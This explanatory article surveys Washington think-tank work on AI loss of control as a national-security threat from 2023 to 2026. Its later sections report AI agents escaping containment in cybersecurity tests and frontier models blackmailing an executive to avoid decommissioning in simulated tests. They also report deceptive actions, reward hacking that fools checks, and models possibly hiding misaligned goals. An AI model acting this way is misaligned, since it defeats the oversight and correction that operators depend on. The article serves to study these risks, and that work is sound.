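# Washington think tanks on AI loss of control as a national security threat, 2023–2026

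## What loss of control means and who in Washington studies it

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would design even more intelligent machines. He added that people would then need to make no further inventions, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For decades, mostly computer scientists and philosophers studied the subject. Since 2023, analysts at several Washington think tanks have taken it up as a national security issue.

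Washington analysts disagree about whether AI loss of control is a national security issue. National security usually concerns adversaries such as states, terrorists and spies, but an AI system could fail with no adversary behind it. Some analysts think such a failure could plainly threaten a country's security, while others at the same think tanks think the idea distracts from nearer dangers.

### Accident, misalignment and loss of control

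An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or behaves unexpectedly, and it doesn't require an attacker. For example, an AI system that balances an electricity company's grid might misread a faulty sensor and cut the power to a hospital.

Misalignment means that a system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. For example, a company that wants fewer outages might train a system to reduce the number of outages in its log, and the system might do this by not logging some of them.

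Loss of control would occur if the engineers noticed this, ordered the system shut down, and found it still running on machines they could no longer access.

The three terms describe different things, so they can overlap. An accident is an event, misalignment is a fault in what a system pursues, and loss of control is a situation people are in. A misaligned system may do little harm for years if its operators can correct it. Loss of control can also happen without a machine that resists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In an active loss of control, the system undermines human control, intentionally or not, while in a passive one people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Grid engineers who approve every recommendation unread after three years without trouble are partway to a passive loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues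 also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that the danger lies in competence, not malevolence. A very capable system that optimises for the wrong objective can do great harm without any ill will.

There is no agreed threshold for how much must go wrong before the term applies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reserve it for a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. A bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets a much lower threshold. By their summary, its "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that acts against human instructions, deviates from established rules, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight, among other things. The doctored outage log would probably have met the bill's definition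 when the engineers found it, but would meet the stricter one only if they could not put it right. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Claims that loss of control has already happened, or never has, therefore need to define the term.

The size of the harm is a separate question. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, and existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Several analysts take catastrophic risk seriously but think existential risk is far-fetched.

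### Misuse, rivalry and the missing adversary

Washington has two older worries about AI, misuse and falling behind a rival. In misuse, a hostile person directs a capable model to attack the grid, for example, and the model does what its user wants. In falling behind, a rival state puts better AI into its armed forces or economy before the United States does, which could happen even if every American system worked perfectly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy, covers both of these and loss of control in a single project. The project page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists dangerous capabilities in fields such as cyber operations and biological weapons, then "future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems", then systemic risks from competition between the United States and China.

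Misuse and rivalry involve an opponent whom a government can watch, deter or punish, but when a system fails by itself there is nobody to deter. This raises the question of why the problem should go to security officials rather than the kind of regulator that certifies aircraft. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that loss of control is an established engineering problem, citing accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices in which complex systems exceeded their operators' ability to step in. The comparison makes the danger more believable, but it also weakens the case for treating it as a security matter, since the United States handles air crashes and faulty medical devices mainly as safety issues. Security analysts have to show that AI failures could be large enough, fast enough or close enough to defence and critical infrastructure to need different treatment.

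Researchers who study loss of control also have less evidence to work with than those who study misuse. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conceded that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, as there was for malicious use. But they thought researchers had already seen all of their proposed warning signs in experiments or deployed products. They wrote this before the incidents of summer 2026.

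### Frontier models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An agent is such a model connected to tools (a web browser, a programming environment, a company's accounts) so it can carry out long tasks by itself. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) noted that the idea of AI systems that pursue goals was not new, but that progress in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had set off excitement about general-purpose systems of this kind. They still called the agents of October 2024 somewhat rudimentary. In March 2026, CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) reported that agents had once finished their tasks quickly, with people meaningfully involved, but that long autonomous runs and sprawling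 exchanges between agents were now increasingly common.

This change made loss of control a practical question. A person reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but an agent that makes a mistake has already sent the payment or changed the code. The longer it works alone, the fewer chances anyone has to catch the mistake. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) reported that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which it considers its own tests unreliable. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed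 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

### The institutions

CNAS has given the subject its clearest institutional home. *Sharper* (2023), a digest of CNAS analysts' work, records its "AI Safety and Stability team" commenting in July 2023 on the voluntary commitments that the White House had just obtained from AI companies. The project is now called AI Security and Stability. The government's AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. It is unclear whether CNAS changed its project's name for similar reasons.

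The project aims to inform government decisions. It draws on four CNAS programmes, covering technology, defence, the Indo-Pacific and economic security, and receives money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Loss of control is one topic within one of its five lines of effort. The other four concern computing power as a means of governing AI, the reliability of military AI, Chinese decision-making, and economic tools such as controls on technology exports. When CNAS (2025) announced three new appointments to the project that December, it described the past year's output as reports on chip smuggling, computing partnerships abroad, AI-enabled cyber weapons and autonomous military systems, a list that did not include loss of control.

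On 10 November 2026 CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion of its work on AI. The lab's page, *AI Policy Lab*, describes a hub where companies, researchers and national security officials can meet and work out policy. The lab's team includes Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, who wrote *The AGI Moment* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). It also includes Ben Hayum, who wrote *Sovereign Agents*, and, as an adjunct, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs. Before co-writing *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Caleb Withers wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on AI catastrophes, with Bill Drexel.

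The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, spends much of its effort bringing together technologists, companies and officials. Its AI Risk Reduction Initiative runs a working group that includes frontier AI companies, safety researchers and academics. In April 2025, members of that group told IST that the laboratories were discussing loss of control in detail while policymakers barely knew what it was. IST then held four closed meetings between April and October and drew on two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, before publishing its report. Steven Kelly, one of the report's three authors, had been a senior cybersecurity official on the National Security Council staff and an FBI agent. IST also runs the AI Risk Barometer, a survey of national security professionals, with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that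 campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is an academic research centre that writes for policymakers. Its work on loss of control grew out of a workshop, and the resulting report on AI agents has eighteen authors. One of them, Chris Painter, is now an adjunct at CNAS.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a much broader foreign-policy institute, frames the subject in terms of rivalry. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page opens with a "race for AI dominance" that will decide who shapes the global order. The page lists four programmes: Economic Security and Technology, the Wadhwani AI Center, the Futures Lab and the Strategic Technologies Program. None has loss of control as its declared subject, though it comes up in their work. Gregory Allen's podcast at the Wadhwani AI Center has hosted Michael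 Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and two people who helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks. In January 2026 CSIS published two papers that bear on the dispute: *Lost in Definition*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, on confusion over the meaning of "agentic AI", and *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Jensen.

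The group also includes two older organisations, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Council on Foreign Relations. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945 because they believed that technically trained people are responsible for how their work is used. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) extends that tradition to AI and global security. FAS also places fellows, and those it introduced in October 2026 in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* are to work on matters such as how the government evaluates frontier models. The Council, a membership organisation, reaches a wider foreign-policy public through its events and its magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, where Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS published "China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe" in 2023.

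### Whose views the reports carry

A think-tank report presents its authors' views. CNAS states in the front matter of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. IST likewise holds its authors solely responsible for their analysis and recommendations, which IST and its supporters do not necessarily endorse. Colleagues at the same institution can therefore publish conflicting views, and "CNAS believes" is usually the wrong way to report what a CNAS analyst wrote.

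CNAS sometimes departs from this rule and writes in its own name, as when it welcomed CAISI's focus on the security risks of agents in its March 2026 recommendations. An institution's choice of projects also shows what it thinks is worth studying, even if that choice commits nobody to a conclusion.

### Reports from 2023 to 2026

Publications have tended to follow events. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the White House commitments of July 2023 prompted the early pieces, and *Sovereign Agents* begins with the summer 2026 disclosures. The main works are listed below by date of publication.

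| Date | Work | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Drexel and Kelley, "China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe" | CNAS, in *Foreign Affairs* |
| 2024 | Drexel and Withers, *Catalyzing Crisis* | CNAS |
| October 2024 | Toner and colleagues, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* | CSET |
| November 2025 | Egan and colleagues, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | CNAS |
| November 2025 | Stix and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Apollo Research |
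| January 2026 | Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen, *Lost in Definition* | CSIS |
| January 2026 | Lonergan and Jensen, *AI and Grand Strategy* | CSIS |
| February 2026 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, *AI Loss of Control Risk* | IST |
| March 2026 | CNAS, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* | CNAS |
| May 2026 | Federation of American Scientists, *Converging Risks* | FAS |
| September 2026 | Scharre, *The AGI Moment* | CNAS |
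| November 2026 | Hayum, *Sovereign Agents* | CNAS |

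## AI catastrophe as an accident problem

The argument that AI could cause a disaster with no enemy behind it reached Washington before ChatGPT was released. Arnold and Toner (2021) made it in *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief. They agreed that deliberate misuse deserved attention, but thought unintended disasters were urgent too. In their account, the machine learning of the time did some tasks so well that even experts trusted it implicitly, yet a small change in its inputs could cause errors, and often nobody could explain why it acted as it did. Companies had so far used it mostly for lower-stakes work such as ranking news feeds and targeting advertisements. Arnold and Toner expected accidents to do far more harm as organisations put the same technology into power plants, hospitals and weapons.

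### Three types of failure and a phantom missile launch

Arnold and Toner use a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers to sort AI failures into three types, and illustrate each with invented but plausible cases. A robustness failure occurs when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In one case, developers train a skin-cancer app mainly on data from northern Europe, and hundreds of people die because it misses cancers on dark skin.

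A specification failure is misalignment that arises because no simple instruction captures everything the designers want. For example, a chip factory might tell its control software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software could then overheat the machines that make the chips, since stopping production would leave the packaging line with nothing to package and so no outages to count.

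An assurance failure occurs when people can't adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. In a hypothetical example, New York's hospitals use an algorithm to route ambulances, and it starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't step in, because the algorithm's earlier odd decisions had turned out well.

Their missile-defence scenario describes a robustness failure. US Strategic Command has a new system, Global Eye, designed to save time because a delay of seconds can make an interceptor miss. It scans gigabytes of data every second and can fire interceptors by itself if its algorithms detect a launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait create a glare on the horizon. The software mistakes the glare for a series of missile launches and fires. China's early-warning radar picks up the interceptors as they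 reach the stratosphere. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

Global Eye doesn't need to be very capable for this to happen. It misreads a picture, and the damage is so great because of what it controls and how little time anyone has to correct it. Two real events inspired the story. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the computer and did not pass on the alarm. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down. Petrov's case suggests that a person between the sensor and the weapon can prevent a catastrophe, though the Vincennes shot down the airliner with people in that position.

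The scenario also depends on the Pentagon letting software fire without human approval, which it could refuse to do. Arnold and Toner think competition pushes organisations into such choices. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which used no machine learning. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. They name four other conditions that make severe accidents more likely: systems whose parts depend on one another in opaque ways, systems too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places. If every car in a driverless fleet uses the same image-recognition software, one flaw could make any of them crash.

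### Catastrophic risk without extinction

By the time Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), the public debate had split between harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and human extinction. They thought the dangers that most concerned security officials fell between the two. They also objected that people often used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

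Drexel and Withers distinguish emergencies, disasters, catastrophes and existential events by how well a state can respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe calls for the highest levels of state response, and it causes many deaths or severe economic damage because the state at first can't manage its effects or mismanages them. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Because the scale depends on the state, a chemical leak that one government contains could become a catastrophe under a government that hides it. This is part of why they think AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China.

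The CNAS report puts catastrophic risks ahead of existential ones on the grounds that they are less speculative and that the capabilities that could cause them are closer to development. CNAS (2024) also called them the more likely of the two when it announced the report. Many AI catastrophes would be versions of threats the US government already prioritizes, such as nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial meltdowns. An official who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may already work on one of these. At *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024), a CNAS panel on the report, the speaker from the Department of Homeland Security came from its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.

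The separation makes the subject easier for officials to take up, but it assumes that a crisis that starts in one category will stay there. A failure that one state can't manage might spread until no state can manage it, particularly if it involves software that copies itself. People who worry mainly about extinction could fairly object that the definitions don't show where the spread would stop.

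In June 2024, Drexel and Withers wrote that deep learning, the technique behind recent AI progress, did not yet significantly alter the existing catastrophic risks in any one domain, at least not in any obvious way. They found this reassuring because government and industry still had time to steer the technology. Two years later, AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped containment.

### The four dimensions of *Catalyzing Crisis*

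Drexel and Withers look to past incidents in finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear command and control for hints of what AI could make worse. They don't try to predict which catastrophe will happen, since that depends on where people use AI. They then sort 22 issues into four "dimensions" of AI safety.

**New capabilities.** This dimension covers dangerous, emergent and latent capabilities. A dangerous capability might be help with making a pathogen. Emergent capabilities appear as models grow, without anyone aiming for them, and latent ones stay hidden in a finished model until somebody finds a way to bring them out. A company could therefore release a model without knowing everything it can do. Much of the danger here is misuse, but such a release is closer to an accident.

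**Technical safety challenges.** Drexel and Withers list alignment and specification gaming, loss of control, robustness, calibration, adversarial attacks, and explainability and interpretability. Most of these fit one of CSET's three types. Calibration is how well a system's confidence matches how often it is right. It matters in the Global Eye story because the system fires only when its confidence is high, and its confidence is high when it misreads a glare. In an adversarial attack, someone designs inputs to fool a system. Arnold and Toner imagine insurgents who paint patterns on school buses so that an Air Force targeting system marks the buses as enemy vehicles. Loss of control is only one of the 22 issues in Drexel and Withers's report, so the report's argument doesn't depend on it.

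**Integrating AI into complex systems.** The record of industrial and military accidents is most useful here. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it in a CSET paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using cases from Tesla's Autopilot, incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and Army and Navy air defence. They find that it can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

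Drexel and Withers also list operator trust, deskilling and enfeeblement, eroded sensitivity to operations (people losing touch with what the system is doing), and the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall". The more work a machine takes over, the worse its operators cope when it fails. A 2026 Military Times opinion article, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, uses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, as an example of the problem. Its makers treated the requirement that an operator confirm its actions as a guarantee of safety, but patients still suffered severe radiation burns.

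Tight coupling, another issue on the list, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow argued that the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresees, and that if the system is also tightly coupled, a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. He called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they will happen sooner or later however careful people are. Perrow's chart of technologies left out AI and even software, but the magazine *Reason* places AI next to nuclear power plants by his criteria. A blog post, *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, argues that language models were complex but loosely coupled until OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside tools. If so, agents raise the risk of this kind of accident even when the underlying model is no more capable. The remaining two issues are emergent behaviour,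 which arises when systems interact, and release and proliferation, the spread of models beyond their makers' reach.

The last dimension covers the conditions under which companies and states develop AI. Drexel and Withers list corporate and geopolitical competition, deficient safety cultures, underinvestment in technical safety research, social resilience (how well a society copes with a shock) and engineering memory life cycles, in which a profession forgets old disasters as the engineers who remember them retire. The chemical industry has long experience of poor safety culture. In *When Principles Erode* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, an engineer recalls a supervisor who said, "We don't have time to worry about what might happen." Nothing went wrong that day, but the engineer thought the attitude made an accident more likely.

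Drexel and Withers expect these problems to cause a catastrophe mostly when they occur together. The Global Eye story involves at least three of them: poor robustness, poor calibration and tight coupling between two countries' warning systems. The focus on combinations makes the argument plausible but hard to test, because a company or agency could fix several problems without knowing whether the remaining ones were enough to cause a disaster.

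Jeffrey Ding concludes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that a Patriot battery's failure in the last days of the Gulf War was not an inevitable, or "normal", accident in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause and a fix existed. The battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the computer for so long without a restart. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the point to Chernobyl, Bhopal and the space shuttle Challenger, where people knew of the hazards but political, economic and social pressures kept them from acting.

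This disagreement affects what governments should do. If Perrow is right about AI, the only reliable protection is to keep it out of the most dangerous systems. If Ding's case is more typical, better testing, reporting and management could prevent most disasters. Drexel and Withers lean towards the second view, calling AI's catastrophic risks manageable.

### What recorded harms have in common

Both reports reason mainly from scenarios and from accidents with other technologies. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, instead studies harms that AI has already caused, using the AI Incident Database. This nonprofit collection held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by October 2025.

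CSET researchers had already reviewed more than 200 of the incidents in detail, tracing the chain of events from the use of an AI system to the harm. They counted an incident only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms in these chains. Because the incidents were not a random sample and the database had grown by over half since the review began in 2023, she then drew 200 incidents at random and checked that the six mechanisms still described them.

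| Mechanism | How harm arises | A recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real women and girls |
| AI misuse | Users do harm with a system against its developers' intentions | State-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attackers make the system misbehave | Users got past ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain instructions for crimes |
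| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of people in a disability programme |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to notice or overrule the system's errors | Britain cancelled thousands of visas after reviewers accepted faulty results from voice-recognition software |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where people use it | Chicago's gunshot detectors took up police time and slowed the response to emergency calls |

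AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. Most incidents were unintentional, which supports Arnold and Toner's claim that accidents deserve as much attention as misuse. Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm had so far depended only weakly on how capable a system was. Many of the harms came from simple, single-purpose tools, and she thinks how people design, test and use a system matters more than its power. These findings fit the Global Eye story well, but they give much less support to the idea that the most capable models are the most dangerous, at least on the record up to 2025.

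The visa case bears directly on military uses of AI. The testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to catch people who had paid someone else to sit an English test for them. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a share high enough to cast doubt on the software itself. ETS required two staff members to agree before it declared a result invalid, much as armed forces require two people to agree before using a nuclear weapon. The reviewers still rejected more than half the flagged tests and classed the rest as questionable. Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software too much and hesitated to move away from its initial answer. If so, a second reviewer adds little protection when both see the software's answer first.

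### Whether small harms predict large ones

Engineers in older industries would say that small failures are informative, and the engineer in AIChE's article describes near misses and weak signals as data rather than noise. The deaths at Dhahran support this, because a specialist who took the timing error seriously could have prevented them. The same mechanism can cause both small and large harms. A reviewer who accepts a bad match from voice-recognition software and an officer who accepts a false missile warning make the same mistake. A record of small mistakes can show which safeguards tend to fail.

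The incident database can't show how often a large disaster will happen. Hoffmann notes that it relies on journalists, so it overrepresents harms that attract attention. It also doesn't count the occasions when AI worked without harming anyone, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it. Some of the most dangerous settings, such as nuclear command, also have safeguards that a benefits office lacks.

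The record gives little information about rare events. Suppose that none of the 1,200 incidents was a catastrophe by Drexel and Withers's definition, and that each had the same independent chance, p, of becoming one. The probability of seeing no catastrophes would be (1 − p)^1,200, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1 in 400. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and at that pace a chance of 1 in 400 would mean about one catastrophe a year. The record is therefore compatible with anything from about one catastrophe a year to none in a century. Real incidents are not independent or equally dangerous, which makes the record even harder to interpret.

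Where records are lacking, researchers have asked experts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Neil Thompson of MIT told MIT Sloan that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

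The comparison is weaker than it sounds because engineers can base estimates for reactors and aircraft partly on decades of operating records and the failure rates of known parts, while the AI figures are opinions about events with no such record. The AI figures also imply a very high total risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the total implied by the experts' answers is lower, but it can't be less than 10%.

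History suggests a lower figure. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post, notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by the post's definition. That definition must be very demanding, since it leaves out Chernobyl and Bhopal. Chernobyl would count under Drexel and Withers's definition, because it required the highest level of state response and the Soviet government mismanaged it at first. The historical record is therefore much weaker evidence against an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl than against AI devastating the world.

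### Where the comparison with reactors and aircraft breaks down

The comparison with past industrial accidents works well for people and organisations, because operators grow complacent, managers ignore warnings and competitors rush, whatever the technology. The political effects may also be similar. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

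The comparison with nuclear power and aviation works less well for testing. Arnold and Toner note that engineers can check many older automated systems by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. Modern AI systems have too many possible behaviours to test them all, and checking a sample of decisions reveals little about extreme cases. Nuclear and aviation regulators can ask for evidence that AI developers don't yet know how to produce.

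Arnold and Toner contrast AI with the space shuttle and nuclear plants because it will be used throughout society, with countless opportunities for something to go wrong. They see this as a reason to expect more accidents. Widespread use could also make learning faster, because people can observe thousands of failures in harmless settings before they trust a system in a dangerous one. That advantage disappears if organisations install the same model everywhere before anyone has studied its failures.

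The greatest difference is that reactors and aircraft don't pursue goals. Safety engineers rely on several barriers, each of which can stop an accident. If a plant has three barriers that each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. Nuclear engineers know that one event can defeat several barriers, as the tsunami did at Fukushima, but a tsunami doesn't adapt when they build a higher wall. An AI system might find a way past all the barriers if they obstruct its objective, and the one-in-a-million estimate would then no longer apply.

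Arnold and Toner partly anticipated this objection. Their chip-factory software destroys expensive machines while pursuing a goal. They also wrote that an AI system might actively resist control because its designers built it that way or because it learned to in training. But their example of resistance is an airliner's autopilot that dampens the pilots' sudden movements of the controls, which is a design flaw rather than a strategy. Neither example involves a system that reacts to attempts to correct it.

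Drexel and Withers list loss of control and alignment among their issues, but most of the catastrophes they describe don't depend on either. They in effect answer the objection by arguing that a financial meltdown or an accidental exchange of weapons fire would be bad enough without an AI that resists control. That is a sound reason for security officials to take AI accidents seriously now, but it doesn't establish whether the safeguards that work for accidents would also hold against a system that works around them.

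## Misaligned AI inside defence and intelligence agencies

In *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on AI in armed forces and intelligence agencies, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu examine systems that might work around their safeguards. They argue that capability has been the main limit on military and intelligence uses so far, because models couldn't analyse messy intelligence reliably, plan a whole operation or run a cyber campaign alone. They expect trust to become the limit as models improve. An agency might have a system that can do a job but not trust it with that job.

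Agencies now contain AI systems by restricting them. A system that analyses intelligence sees only some of the data, one that helps plan operations can't issue orders, and one that supports cyber operations runs in an isolated environment with people watching. Agencies give up more by keeping these restrictions as the systems improve, because an excellent AI analyst is more useful with more data and an excellent hacking tool is most useful on the open internet. Withers and colleagues therefore expect growing pressure to lift the restrictions, and think the advantage will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

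Armed forces have worked with unreliable machines for a long time, so the argument depends on misalignment being a different kind of problem.

### How misalignment differs from unreliability

The timing error at Dhahran was an ordinary software fault. In 2003 Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software.

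Modern AI is harder to test, as Arnold and Toner had already noted, and Withers and colleagues argue that misalignment adds three further difficulties.

More capability can make a misaligned system worse. It reduces mistakes that happen because a system isn't good enough, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may find more of them.

Testing can also miss the problem. A system with the wrong objective may behave correctly in every situation the testers thought of, then act wrongly in the field when it first meets a situation where its objective and the intended one require different actions.

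Finally, a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. An imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one keeps optimising for the wrong goal, so its errors can add up to a systematic weakness. It is also more likely to counteract attempts to correct it.

An enemy who tampers with a model could make it behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help to detect both problems. But misalignment can arise from ordinary training with no enemy involved.

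### Two ways to learn the wrong objective

Reward hacking means that a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. In an experiment OpenAI described in 2017, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Withers and colleagues expect similar shortcuts from models that write code, which may exploit loopholes to pass automated checks, and from models that write analysis, which may learn to look rigorous without being rigorous.

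In goal misgeneralisation, the designers reward the right thing, but the system learns something else because training never forces it to tell the two apart. Researchers trained an agent to get through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Better measurement of success, such as a second camera, might have corrected the robotic arm, but it would not have helped here, because the agent really did reach the coin every time in training. Only more varied courses would have revealed the problem. The military equivalent might be a system that has learned to win engagements without regard for escalation.

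Neither the arm nor the coin-seeking agent had any concept of deception. Withers and colleagues think large language models could recognise that their behaviour differs from what people want, and hide the difference, because the models are trained on vast amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and lying.

### An invented example: a model that finds missile launchers

In a hypothetical example, an air force trains a model to find enemy missile launchers in satellite images. In peacetime the launchers nearly always travel in convoy with a fuel truck and a command vehicle, so the model learns to flag convoys. Testers try it on 1,000 images from enemy exercises, half of which show a launcher. When war breaks out, the enemy hides most of its launchers singly, and civilians start travelling in convoys for safety.

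| | Exercise images | Wartime images |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in a convoy | 490 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Images without a launcher that show a convoy | 10 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Images the model judges correctly | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Flagged images that show no launcher | 10 of 500 (2%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

A model that really detected launchers but made random mistakes in 2% of images would also score 98%, so the air force can't tell from the score which model it has. A tester who studied the 20 mistakes one by one might notice that they all involve lone launchers or ordinary convoys. If every launcher in the exercises had travelled in a convoy, and nothing else had, there would have been no mistakes to study.

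Suppose an earlier version of the model recognised convoys correctly only 90% of the time. It would have scored 88.4% on the exercise images and 42% in the war. Perfecting its recognition would have raised the test score to 98% but lowered its wartime accuracy to 40%. In a yes-or-no task like this one, if the model judges the proxy correctly with probability q, and the proxy matches the true goal in a share a of cases, the model's accuracy is qa + (1 − q)(1 − a). Greater capability, meaning a higher q, therefore lowers accuracy only when a is below one half, so that the proxy is wrong more often than right. Withers and colleagues write only that improvement "might" worsen outcomes.

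In the same example, suppose commanders require the model to flag a target on three separate satellite passes before an attack. A model that made random, independent errors 2% of the time would wrongly flag the same target on all three passes in about 8 cases per million. The misaligned model would flag the same civilian convoy on every pass, so the requirement would not protect the convoy. If analysts then recorded such convoys as confirmed launchers and trained the next version on them, that version would learn the wrong rule more firmly.

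A sceptic could call this a robustness failure, like the skin-cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin. The two differ little in a system that only sorts images, since in both cases the training images didn't represent the images it was used on. They differ much more in a system that acts. The coin-seeking agent ran and jumped competently to the wrong place, and an agent with email, code and credentials could competently pursue the wrong goal for days. The distinction in *Off Target* therefore matters most for the long-running agents that agencies are only beginning to use.

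### Evidence from frontier models

The best-known evidence is a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers placed leading models in a simulated company where the models could read employees' emails and send their own. In one scenario, a model learned of an executive's affair, which it could use to prevent its own decommissioning. Withers and colleagues report that leading models regularly resorted to blackmail.

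Later results from the same tests were much better. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that it ran about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of these scenarios, including some that tempted models to sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice. Earlier Claude models had often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then decided it was justified. Anthropic also wrote that it had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

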